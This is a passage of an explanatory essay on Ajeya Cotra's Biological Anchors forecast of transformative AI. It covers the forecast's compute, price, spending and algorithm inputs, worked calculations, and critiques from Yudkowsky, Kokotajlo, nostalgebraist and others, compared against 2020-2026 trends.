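The economist David Roodman reviewed an early draft in April 2020. His main criticism, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was of the report's "ecumenical" approach, which keeps every anchor and mixes them together. Another way to combine estimates is to treat them as separate measurements of the same quantity and give the more precise ones more weight. The choice of method greatly affects how uncertain the answer looks. For example, two estimates of 10^31 and 10^37 FLOP, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, give a central value of 10^34 under both methods. The combined standard deviation is about two orders of magnitude if they are treated as independent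 measurements, but more than four if they are mixed equally.

A mixture seems the better choice for the anchors because they are rival accounts of what training involves. If the lifetime anchor is right, the evolution anchor is wrong. The anchors also share inputs, particularly the estimate of the brain's speed, so they aren't independent. But adding more anchors doesn't by itself narrow a mixture, and a mixture can keep giving weight to ideas that closer study would eliminate.

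Cotra later moved towards shorter horizons herself. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) explains that she had come to think AI could have a transformative effect by automating most research on machine learning, since that would quickly lead to AI that could do the rest. Such a system might not need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, because programmers have produced a huge amount of code for it to learn from, and most of the thinking behind a program is visible in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the work that went into it. She had not seen much evidence that meta-learning was starting to require little computation, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would depend on it.

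She therefore added an anchor for language models scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one subjective second. She did not expect developers to train such a model on prediction alone, but she expected any other training to need far less data. The formula *H* × 10^30 gives about 10^30 FLOP for this anchor, roughly a thirtieth of the figure for the middle of the short-horizon band and ten million times what AlphaStar used.

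## From required computation to a date

To turn a training requirement into a date, a forecaster has to estimate how fast the requirement will shrink and how fast the amount of computation that projects can afford will grow. Cotra made three forecasts, each from 2025 to 2100. In each, the input improves at a steady rate at first and then levels off near a ceiling.

| Input | Value in 2025 | Rate of change | Ceiling |
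|---|---|---|---|
| Computation needed for a given result | Depends on the anchor | Halves every two to three years | 10 to 100,000 times less than at the start, depending on the anchor |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | Doubles every 2.5 years | 10^24 |
| Spending on one training run | $1 billion | Doubles about every two years | 1% of the largest country's GDP |

### Better algorithms

Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019, stopping each one when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the oldest of them. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, and the requirement halved about every 16 months.

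Cotra assumed slower progress, with the required computation halving every two to three years, or every three and a half for the slowest anchor. Hadshar quotes her reasons in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Image classification has a simple benchmark that many researchers can work on directly, but nobody has trained a transformative model, so any savings in training one have to come as a by-product of other work. Those savings may also require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

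These are good reasons to slow the rate, but how much to slow it is a guess. Over 20 years, a halving every 16 months cuts the requirement about 33,000-fold, while a halving every two and a half years cuts it only 256-fold. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" about the rate and that some readers would want a faster one than the measured rate.

The ceiling varies because an anchor with a low requirement leaves less room for algorithms to become more efficient. If the lifetime anchor is right, the algorithms of 2020 are already fairly close to the brain's efficiency. Cotra also allowed for breakthroughs that make an impossibly expensive training run feasible, by lowering the chance that no anchor's computation is enough, from 10% in 2025 to 3% in 2100.

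### Cheaper computation

The starting price comes from the cost of renting a V100 chip, about $1 an hour in 2020. The chip can do about 10^14 FLOP/s, but Cotra assumed that training would use only a third of that. A dollar therefore buys 10^14 × 3,600 / 3, or about 10^17 FLOP.

She assumed that computation per dollar would double every 2.5 years, a compromise between two past trends. It had doubled every one to two years until the mid-2000s, then every three to four years from 2008 to 2018. She thought the recent trend was more informative, but didn't want to project ten years of slow progress over a period several times as long. A technical adviser also told her that the A100, the V100's successor, was enough of an improvement to suggest a doubling time of two to two and a half years.

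*Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts written at Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative, sets out how Cotra thought chips might improve over about 20 years. More efficient transistors would give a factor of 3, and designs specialised for neural networks a factor of 6. Once designs changed more slowly, manufacturers could spread their research costs over more chips, accept lower prices and benefit from economies of scale, and each of these three changes would give a factor of 2. Together the factors multiply to 144, or a doubling every 2.8 years, which is slightly slower than the rate in her model. The ceiling allows about six orders of magnitude of further improvement, half as many as in the previous 60 years.

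*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that this forecast is too optimistic and gives an 80% chance that hardware will fall short of it. It expects the price of computation to keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly as chips approach physical limits. One reader replied that the price of computation in general is the wrong measure, since chips made for AI, faster connections between them and less precise arithmetic could all lower the cost of a large training run.

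Another reader pointed to the cost of chip factories, which doubles roughly every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. At those rates, by about 2080 a single leading factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year. Newer factories also produce far more computing power, so their rising cost hasn't made each chip much more expensive. But at some point nobody could afford to build the next factory, and the old price trend would be hard to sustain. Cotra considered the price forecast the most likely of her estimates to be "knowably mistaken", because she hadn't interviewed hardware experts or read the industry's forecasts. She trusted it most for the years up to about 2040.

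### Bigger budgets

The most expensive published training run Cotra knew of was AlphaStar's, at about $1 million. She guessed that companies had already spent two to eight times as much on unpublished runs. Reaching $1 billion in 2025 would mean doubling the largest budget about every six months. She thought this was consistent with recent growth and with what companies like Google could afford.

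Rohin Shah, commenting on *Draft report on AI timelines*, thought this was closer to an upper bound than to a best guess. If a whole project costs ten times as much as its final training run, a $1 billion run implies a $10 billion project, or about 40% of what Google spent on research and development in a year. Another commenter thought everything depended on competition. If rivals could easily copy an AI service, profits would be thin, and companies might not try another $100 million run after the first one that lost money. If rivals couldn't, revenue would pay for ever larger runs. Cotra expected the industry to end up between these extremes.

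For the years after 2025 she worked backwards from 2040. The largest technology companies each held $50 billion to more than $100 billion in cash and were worth close to $1 trillion. She thought such a company might borrow 10 to 50% of its value for a project this promising, so it could spend hundreds of billions of dollars by 2040. She put the final training run at $100 billion, since the whole project would cost perhaps two to ten times as much as that run. To grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, spending would have to double every 2.3 years, which she rounded to two. Hadshar lists the doubling time as 2.5 years.

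Cotra based the spending ceiling on government megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's US GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Cotra thought a country might value transformative AI more and spend 1% of GDP a year for five years, or 5% of a year's GDP in total. If a fifth of that pays for the final training run, the run costs 1% of a year's GDP.

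### The year 2040 by hand

The three forecasts give a rough answer for any year. For 2040:

- **Price.** A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. Twenty years at 2.5 years per doubling is eight doublings, a factor of 256, so a dollar buys 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP.
- **Spending.** Fifteen years of doubling every two years turns $1 billion into $181 billion. This is under the ceiling, which would be about $380 billion if US GDP grew by 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020.
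- **Computation.** Multiplying the two gives about 5 × 10^30 FLOP.
- **Algorithms.** If the requirement halves every 2.5 years from 2020, algorithms are also 256 times as efficient. The run is therefore worth about 10^33 FLOP in 2020 terms.

That is about 100 times the short-horizon anchor's median, a third of the genome anchor's and about a twenty-fifth of the medium-horizon anchor's. It falls far short of the long-horizon and evolution anchors.

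An anchor's median is the middle of a wide range, so 10^33 FLOP could be enough even if the medium-horizon anchor is right. Cotra said she was aiming for roughly five orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side. If that is a 95% range on a normal curve, the standard deviation is 2.5 orders of magnitude, which gives these rough probabilities.

| Anchor | Median requirement | Chance that the 2040 run is enough, if this anchor is right | Weight | Contribution to the total |
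|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 98% | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 FLOP | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 44% | 10% | 4% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 29% | 30% | 9% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 FLOP | 2% | 15% | Under 1% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | Under 0.1% | 10% | About 0% |

The total is about 34%. Cotra's model gives 8% for 2030 and 47% for 2050, and a straight line between them passes through about 27% in 2040. The hand calculation is probably too high because it leaves out the ceilings and uses the same rate of algorithmic progress for every anchor.

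If the true requirement were ten times Cotra's estimate, a forecast date in the 2030s would be about two and a half years later, and one in the 2050s about four years later. Until about 2042, the three trends together multiply the effective computation available to a project by ten every 2.6 years. Spending then reaches its ceiling and can grow only as fast as GDP, so a tenfold increase takes nearly four years.

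### The 2052 result

The full model gives a median of 2052 for the year when someone could afford to train a transformative model. Cotra rounded this to 2050 for her median forecast of TAI itself. She also varied the inputs, and considered 2040 the most aggressive plausible median and 2080 the most conservative. Alexander later judged the headline forecast about twenty years too late in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

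Holden Karnofsky cited the result as evidence that TAI was likely this century no matter how one ran the analysis. Someone replying under *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report* objected that this was true only "by the slimmest of margins", because conservative inputs put the median right at 2100.

### What would happen in 2052

In the median case, 2052 is the year when the richest willing project could afford one very large training run. The forecast does not include the remaining steps. Someone would still have to decide to do the run, spend several times as much again on staff and preliminary experiments, and finish the training. They would then have to make the AI system reliable enough to sell, and the economy would have to adopt it.

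The training computation could take a long time to finish. Filan pointed out to Cotra on AXRP that a computer doing 10^20 FLOP/s would need about 10^5 days, or roughly 300 years, to do 10^30 FLOP. She thought parallel processing would probably make the delay manageable for the short and medium horizons, but was much less sure about long horizons and the evolution anchor. Allowing for the delay would mainly have made late dates later, and she had concentrated on the chance of early ones. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022) guessed that, after the computation became affordable, it would take up to four years before someone had engineered and trained the model and it had transformed the economy.

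Cotra makes the same distinction in her own forecasts. The model gives a 10% chance that the run will be affordable by 2031, but when a commenter asked about TAI, she said its probability would reach 10% sometime between 2031 and 2036.

A shortage of training data is only one reason TAI could arrive later than the date when someone can afford the training run. According to Shah's summary of the report, planning a training run in detail also tends to reveal new problems, for example that the model might be unreliable or that the scaling laws might stop holding. Regulation, a global catastrophe or a loss of interest in AI could also stall research.

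TAI could come earlier if specialised models were a cheaper way to reach it. A model with uneven abilities would also probably be easier to build than one with the same balance of abilities as a human, and progress might slow near the ceilings without stopping.

Cotra thought these roughly cancelled out at the median, but not at the extremes. Easier routes take time to find, so her model probably overstates the chance of TAI in the near future and understates it for later decades. Shah expected more delay than she did, partly because developers would have to make the AI safe enough to use and partly because he thought a public backlash was plausible. For these reasons alone, he would have moved a 2052 median to 2055 or 2060 instead of rounding it down.

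The year 2052 isn't a forecast of the point of no return either. One commenter wanted to use the report's framework to forecast the AI-induced point of no return instead of TAI. That would require estimating the computation needed to train AI that could end people's influence over the outcome, which might well be less than TAI needs. Hobbhahn thinks AI can become dangerous with less ability than it needs to transform the economy, and expects serious dangers 5 to 15 years before TAI. At the growth rates in the hand calculation, a requirement a thousand times smaller would move a median of 2052 to about 2041.

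The point of no return could also come after the run becomes affordable, or never. Perhaps nobody will train the model, or its developers will keep it under control and leave people time to act. By Kokotajlo's arguments, the point of no return is more likely to come before TAI than after it. It is harder to say whether it would come before or after the run becomes affordable.

### Single numbers for uncertain trends

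The main criticism in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* is that Cotra uses single best guesses for prices, spending and algorithmic progress, so the final forecast leaves out uncertainty about those inputs and looks more certain than it should. Hobbhahn also calls the model overconfident for this reason, and compensated by making his personal forecast wider than his adjusted version of the model.

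Cotra agreed. She replied to a commenter that the right technique would include "pretty wide" uncertainty about algorithmic progress, and that adding it was one of the most important directions for future work. She also told Filan that her own distribution was somewhat wider than the model's output.

Adding uncertainty about what a project can do would change the forecast only modestly, because the requirement is already very uncertain. The standard deviations of independent quantities combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. With the anchors and weights in the table, the requirement has a standard deviation of about four orders of magnitude. Even if the forecast of what a project can do had a standard deviation of three, the combined standard deviation would be only about five.

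The extra width would make early dates more likely as well as late ones, as a reader of the critique pointed out. The chance of success rises from 11% to 16% in a year when a project can do five orders of magnitude less computation than the median requirement, and falls from 89% to 84% in a year when it can do five orders of magnitude more. The median stays the same, so anyone who wants a later one has to argue that the best guesses are wrong, as the critique does separately for the price of computation.

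Different best guesses can change the forecast date a lot. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked superforecasters about similar quantities, and Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model. The superforecasters expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years, starting from $35 million in 2024. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, expecting the computation required to halve every 1.6 years. With their inputs, the median moved from 2052 to about 2090, and the chance that training a transformative model would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%.

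Slow growth in spending made the most difference. The superforecasters' figures imply that the largest run in 2040 would use about 10^27 FLOP, thousands of times less than in the hand calculation. The comparison isn't exact, because their questions covered the retail price of chips and progress on image classification alone. Their forecast for spending in 2024 was also too low by the time Hadshar wrote. But the comparison shows that forecasters can disagree about the budget by several orders of magnitude, which isn't visible when the model uses a single number.

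The critique concludes that Bio Anchors barely narrows the range of plausible dates. Before 2020, its author expected AI in very roughly 10 to 100 years, and saw little reason to change that estimate. Cotra told Filan that her uncertainty spanned a similar range, about 10 to 80 years. She thought the report was more useful for arguing against people confident in extreme dates, such as those who expected AI any day because computers had caught up with the brain.

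Karnofsky defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised but still found the method useful. He had argued that computation would probably become so plentiful this century that a project could afford the amount required even on very conservative estimates. Cotra's ceilings only just support this. In 2100, 1% of US GDP would be about $2.2 trillion, which at 10^24 FLOP per dollar would buy 2 × 10^36 FLOP. With algorithms 100,000 times as efficient, that is equivalent to 2 × 10^41 FLOP in 2020 terms, about twice the median for the evolution anchor. According to the critique, this bound depends on the same optimistic forecast of prices, and with Cotra's conservative inputs nobody could come close to affording the evolution anchor's computation by 2100.

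## Objections to forecasting from biological anchors

Critics can replace one of Cotra's inputs and get a different date while keeping her method, but Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks no choice of inputs would make the method work. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", presents imaginary arguments between him and a series of people who derive a date for AI from a quantity in biology. The series runs from the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988 to Open Philanthropy in 2020, and everyone in it believes they have fixed their predecessor's mistake.

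### Did Moravec's forecast fail?

Moravec estimated from studies of the retina that the brain does about 10^13 operations a second, and projected when computers would match it. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and strong AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive. Around 2006 somebody on the internet concluded that Moravec had measured the wrong thing, because running a brain takes much less computation than designing one. This person estimated that brains had done roughly 10^43 operations over the whole of evolution, which put AI far in the future. Cotra revised the approach again by estimating how much computation training would take.

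Several commenters on the essay say that Moravec never forecast strong AI for 2010. His book *Mind Children* (1988) has a section headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. In it, he expected brain-matching hardware to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. His later writings don't fit a 2010 forecast either. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he raised the requirement to 10^14 operations a second and put the $1,000 machine at about 2030. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

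This considerably weakens the claim that the trick never works. A forecast for 2028 has not failed yet, and in 2026 it looks better than most of what people wrote about AI in 1988. But that doesn't vindicate Moravec's reasoning. A computer running at 10^13 operations a second would need about 100 trillion years to do the 3 × 10^34 FLOP of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. If she is even roughly right about how much computation training takes, Moravec's date could only come true by luck.

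Yudkowsky's second historical argument uses a rule he credits to Charles Platt, that forecasts of strong AI always put it thirty years away. A 2020 report with a median of 2050 fits that rule. He suspects that the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had to choose with little evidence, allowed the model to produce a date that already sounded reasonable. Kokotajlo considered this a major point of dispute and brought up a collection of past predictions. Another commenter saw that predictions in it since 1994 were typically about 35 years ahead of the date they were made. A bias among forecasters is a reason to check the inputs, but it can't show that the method is invalid. Yudkowsky uses a different argument for that claim.

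### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky thinks it is as mistaken to predict AGI's arrival date from the brain's computation as from its energy use. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains use computation, or how the first AGI will, so a forecast based on computation seems more reasonable.

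In his view the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power building it takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. He uses a joke law to show that knowing the rate of change exactly doesn't help predict the date if the starting point is made up. Under this law, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. If the cleverest people have an IQ of 190 and the minimum today is 200, the danger begins in 15 years, but if the minimum is 230, it begins in 60.

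Bio Anchors has an input for each of the three. The dispute is over whether brains are evidence about the 2020 training requirement. One commenter defended the comparison by arguing that if nobody had ever estimated the computation done by a brain or by evolution, learning those figures would surely help. The commenter added that a forecaster can also put a probability distribution on the remaining unknown, which is how efficient AI will be compared with a brain. Yudkowsky replies that a wide distribution does not help if the number at its centre is meaningless.

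One weakness of the analogy with watts is that a model trained with a given number of operations performs the same however much energy its chips use, so energy has no fixed relation to ability. Scaling laws do give a measured relation between computation and ability, at least for one kind of model at a time. Carl Shulman made the related point in the comments that forecasters have good reason to give computation the most attention, because over the history of AI it has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few.

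But scaling laws relate computation to a model's errors, and relating those errors to human ability still requires a comparison with the brain. Another commenter described experiments with chess programs that show how the relation between computation and ability can change. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computing power, and the old software on modern hardware could have won it for over 1,000 times less money. Hardware seems to matter more by this test. The result reverses if the target is the standard of play in 2015, because the old programs could hardly have reached it with any amount of hardware. A forecaster in 1995 who knew only the old software would have badly misjudged the computing power needed for 2015-level chess.

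### The next way of building AI

Yudkowsky expects the forecast to overestimate the compute needed, because the most efficient known way of building a mind requires less compute as knowledge accumulates. He suggests that in 1960, someone with unlimited computing power and no understanding of brains might have had to re-run evolution. Training by gradient descent cut the compute required by about ten orders of magnitude. He sees no reason for the decline to stop there, and every reason for companies to look for a method that needs less compute than the training run Cotra describes.

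He also thinks nobody can predict the next method. When Moravec wrote, AI mostly meant programs that searched through possible moves, and these programs needed no vast training phase. Even in 2007, the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar machine learning contest, averaged the outputs of 107 separate models. At the time, there was no standard way to improve a single model's answers by using more computation.

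The character representing Open Philanthropy in the dialogue replies that the model already allows for better algorithms by halving the required computation every two to three years. Yudkowsky calculates that, at that rate, someone with the techniques of 2006 and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power should have been able to produce professional-level Go play, which he doesn't believe. Cotra answers in the comments that good researchers could have matched AlphaGo several years early, given significantly more computation and the two to five years her definition allows. Nobody is going to test this, and her reply also blurs the line between old and new algorithms, because a team that spends five years learning to use enormous computers may well invent new techniques.

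In a reply to Yudkowsky that December, Karnofsky agreed with much of the premise. He wrote that AI would almost certainly not come from the blind trial and error in Cotra's model. He expected narrow systems to earn money, attract researchers and generate data, until some combination of AIs could automate enough of science. He thought a breakthrough inspired by neuroscience could make the calculation irrelevant, but he saw no particular reason to expect one within 15 years.

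Five years later, the evidence so far favors Karnofsky on that point. Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds no shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted. The closest was in 2024, when companies began having models do more computation while answering, but Alexander doesn't think this change was big enough to invalidate the framework. Yudkowsky also guessed that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain with the training methods of the time, would stop improving at about the level of GPT-4. Nobody has tested exactly that, but developers have since built neural networks much more capable than GPT-4.

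Alexander still credits Yudkowsky with being right that Cotra's date was too late. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either neural networks would succeed soon or researchers would find something better well before 2050. The first possibility now looks right. This counts against Cotra's forecast, but it is an odd objection to her method, because AI has advanced by roughly the route she assumed.

Yudkowsky's own forecast is harder to score, because he declined to give a median and said that naming years was harmful. In his 2022 review for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander found little more than a not entirely serious even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan about 2030. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that it says biological forecasting "never works" without comparing it to anything. To show that biological forecasts do badly, a critic has to say which other forecasts did better. Yudkowsky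 holds that people who don't know should say so, and should expect at most about two years' warning. That may be sound advice about confidence, but a foundation deciding what to fund for the next decade has to act on some distribution over timelines, even an unstated one.

### Is it all Moore's law?

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model mostly restates one assumption, that Moore's law continues. Here Moore's law means that computation keeps getting cheaper, though strictly it is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If the price falls for long enough, some project will be able to afford any amount of computation, including enough to re-run evolution.

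Alexander admits in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that he never entirely understood this objection. The forecast does assume that Moore's law lasts until the computation is affordable, just as it assumes that no meteor hits the Earth first. Given that assumption, the model is still useful for calculating when the computation will become affordable.

Roughly half of the probability for 2040 depends on Moore's law making computation cheaper. The hand calculation for that year gave a project the equivalent of about 10^33 FLOP in 2020 terms and a 34% chance of success. If the price of computation had stayed at its 2020 level while budgets and algorithms improved as Cotra expected, the project would have 256 times less computation, and its chance would fall to about 16%.

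Nostalgebraist's argument is stronger for the later years of the forecast. If computation stayed at its 2025 price, 1% of US GDP in 2100 would buy about 9 × 10^29 FLOP. Even if algorithms became 100,000 times as efficient, the largest improvement Cotra allows for any anchor, this would be equivalent to 9 × 10^34 FLOP. That is about a thousandth of the long-horizon anchor's median and a millionth of the evolution anchor's. So the claim that nearly any amount of computation will be affordable this century depends mainly on chips becoming cheaper.

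The far end matters less now, because most current forecasts have AI arriving long before chips could reach Cotra's ceiling. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was right about the more general point that a complicated-looking model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist had also mentioned in passing how little research supported the figure for algorithmic progress, and Alexander attributes most of the error in the forecast date to that figure.

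### A trillion times more computation

Kokotajlo accepts Cotra's framework but disagrees about its inputs. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he imagines that a fairy visits the Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers who would have trained AlphaStar or GPT-3 with about 10^23 FLOP now have 10^35. Kokotajlo asks how likely they would be to produce TAI by the end of 2020, which is the same as asking how likely it is that the 2020 training requirement is 10^35 FLOP or less. By his reading, Cotra's distribution gives about 50%.

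To help readers answer, he describes five projects:

- "OmegaStar" enlarges AlphaStar ten-million-fold, to about the size of a human brain, and learns 30,000 video games as well as how to predict text and video.
- "Amp(GPT-7)" is a language model a million times larger than GPT-3. People chain its answers together into bureaucracies that split up tasks, check the results and write new functions.
- "Crystal Nights" simulates evolution in a virtual world and breeds the creatures for intelligence. By Cotra's estimate it would have to be a million times more efficient than nature was.
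- "Skunkworks" invents machines by testing thousands of variants in very detailed simulations.
- "Neuromorph" scans a brain, fills in the missing details at random and runs the result for a simulated year. It then repeats this with 100,000 brains over 100,000 generations.

Kokotajlo finds it hard to imagine all five failing. His own answer is 99%, which he lowers to 90% out of respect for people who disagree and to allow for problems he hasn't thought of.

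Suppose a forecaster raises the probability below 10^35 FLOP from 50% to 80% and spreads the extra 30 percentage points in proportion to the probability already there. Every probability below that mark then grows by a factor of 1.6, so the year that previously had a 31% chance becomes the new median. The table applies this factor to the Bio Anchors results, with linear interpolation between 8% in 2030 and 47% in 2050.

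| Chance that 10^35 FLOP is enough | Earlier probabilities multiplied by | Chance that training is affordable by 2030 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Cotra) | 1 | 8% | 2052 |
| 65% | 1.3 | 10% | 2046 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 13% | 2042 |
| 90% (Kokotajlo) | 1.8 | 14% | 2040 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 16% | 2039 |

Kokotajlo's own estimate for the 80% case is also about 2040. This single judgment moves the median by about ten years, which is a large change, but even near-certainty that 10^35 FLOP is enough doesn't bring the median close to 2030. Kokotajlo calls the calculation conservative because it leaves a cliff in the probability distribution at 10^35 FLOP. Someone who is 80% sure that 10^35 is enough should also think that 10^34 very likely is, which shifts more probability to earlier years.

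The extra probability could also lie near the top of the range, because someone might believe that these projects would work, but only by using nearly all of the trillionfold increase in compute. If all 30 percentage points went to amounts of compute that become affordable between 2045 and 2052, the median would move only to about 2047, and the chance for 2030 would stay at 8%. An argument about a trillionfold increase is, by itself, weak evidence about a millionfold one, and Kokotajlo thought the millionfold increase was the one that mattered for 2030.

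A reviewer liked the exercise but wanted more reason to think that the five systems would be transformative. Kokotajlo conceded that he had described how they would be trained and left readers to work out what they could do, because he was short of space and uneasy about sketching AGI designs in public. The gap matters because the 90% estimate is about what the systems would achieve. A reader who knows that OmegaStar has mastered 30,000 games still doesn't know whether it could run a laboratory or a payroll department.

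Rohin Shah described a small-scale test of Neuromorph, one of the five projects, using the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Simulating 100 worms for a day each, over 100 generations, would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP and cost around $3. He asked why nobody had done this for worms if Neuromorph would probably work for people. Kokotajlo replied that small brains may be harder to copy, because a worm's genes can specify each connection while a human brain has to learn most of its own. Shah pointed out that even if the worm version were a hundred times harder, it would cost about $300. Kokotajlo already rated Neuromorph the least likely of the five to work, though still above 50%, and this exchange is a good reason to rate it lower.

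Later developments have supported Amp(GPT-7) the most. By 2026 companies were selling language models that split up tasks, call other programs and write their own code, trained with about a billionth of the 10^35 FLOP that Kokotajlo imagines. These models have not sped up economic growth tenfold, so they don't settle his question, but they make a low answer to it harder to defend.

### A bound or a best guess?

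Some critics object that AI won't arrive the way Cotra's Bio Anchors model assumes. Karnofsky's general answer was that he used the model to judge which probabilities a reasonable person could defend, not to pinpoint a year. A climate model is designed to include every major influence on temperature and produce a best guess, whereas Bio Anchors leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter.

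| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with | Bio Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | About 20% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | Over 50% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% | 78% |

The figure of 20% again comes from a straight line between 2030 and 2050. The last column is for when training becomes affordable.

If the model gave only a latest plausible date, Karnofsky's probabilities should have been higher than the model's, because TAI could also arrive by routes that need less compute. For 2060 and 2100 they are lower, which he partly explains. On most subjects, being "mildly surprised" if something hadn't happened by 2060 would mean a chance of 60 to 65%, but he lowered this to 50% because he felt that such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof. He was treating the model's output as roughly a central estimate and then adding caution.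 Cotra treated it as a central estimate more openly, by adopting the model's rounded median as her own.

Karnofsky also used the analysis to argue against early dates. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the probability of TAI by 2036 above 50%, because long-horizon training would still be unaffordable, 15 years might be too short to assemble the right data, and he saw no new paradigm on the way. But an upper limit on the date of TAI can't show that an early date is unlikely. Cotra now thinks it more likely than not that a self-sufficient AI population will exist by early 2036. That milestone is at least as demanding as TAI, so her view is probably outside the range he allowed.

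Yudkowsky denies that the model gives even an upper limit, since nobody knew whether the assumed kind of network could reach human ability at any size. His imaginary opponent asks how he can know that the forecast date is too late if the estimate is uninformative. He concedes that there is "some justice to that", but replies that he thinks the date is too late on grounds unrelated to the method. A looser version of the upper limit has held up better than his doubt about it, since progress with neural networks makes it less likely that the approach cannot work at all. But readers took much more than an upper limit from the report, whose best-known result was a median.

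### What Open Philanthropy believed

Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025) charges that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement around it, especially in Oxford, let badly reasoned beliefs control their money. He recalls staff telling him that Cotra's report, and one by Carlsmith that put the risk of AI catastrophe at about 5%, represented the view they would use to judge his institute's funding requests. He asks whether anyone who expected AI within 30 years, or put the chance of ruin above 10%, controlled substantial grants before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. He would not count tolerating dissent or conceding a 10% chance of AI by 2036, which he compares to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will go down within the week.

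One commenter replied that many staff had held such views and that these views did shape grants. According to the commenter, people focused on worlds where AI came soon and was dangerous because they thought they could do the most good there. The commenter thought most of the AI safety money went toward those worlds. This agrees with Cotra's account that the foundation wanted the report to check the chance of an early arrival. An engineer on Davidson's later model, which moved the median to 2043, said that its basic argument existed by December 2021. These are recollections, and nobody in the discussion checked the individual grants. They still count against the claim that a 30-year median governed the spending, though not against the claim that it governed the foundation's public image.

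The charge against Oxford has less support. In a reply to the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a participant in a 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute listed the median AGI dates of eight people: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median of those dates is 2034. Another commenter recalled that Toby Ord's median in the same year was 15 years away.

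Some people responded by discussing Yudkowsky's own forecasting record. Besides making the bet about 2030, he wrote in December 2022 that parents conceiving a child then "may have a fair chance" of seeing it reach kindergarten. A commenter read this as a median of about 2028 for AI killing everyone, and thought Cotra's forecast might turn out to be closer. Yudkowsky said he had mainly been saying "I don't know", and had named a direction only because people insisted.

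Yudkowsky's best new evidence came from Kokotajlo, who recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each input to the value he thought most accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can give 2030 as easily as 2050, people must start with an intuition and choose inputs to fit it. Kokotajlo said that, as he remembered it, the spreadsheet had changed his intuitions. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said that he uses a model partly to spell out his intuitions and partly to find out where they are wrong.

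## How the forecast's inputs compare with 2020 to 2026

We can now check most of Cotra's inputs against six years of data. Companies have trained much larger models, and researchers have estimated how much these models cost, how much computation they took and how quickly algorithms improved. Only the training requirement remains untested, because nobody has trained a transformative model.

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the forecast's inputs with actual growth, using John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's 2023 model, an extension of Bio Anchors. According to Crox's data, which come from Epoch AI, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected about 3.6-fold. Most of the gap comes from algorithms, which improved about 3-fold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold.

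The 3.6 is easy to misread because the retrospective also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in physical computation alone, before the factor of 3 for algorithms. It also lies between two rates in Cotra's forecast, in which effective compute grows 7-fold a year until 2025 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards. Those rates combine spending, which quadruples each year until 2025 and then grows about 1.4-fold a year, with prices and algorithms, which each improve about 1.3-fold a year.

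Epoch AI's trend for physical computation is also higher than the retrospective's. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) puts it at 4.5-fold a year, which would make effective compute grow 13.5-fold a year.

| Input | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
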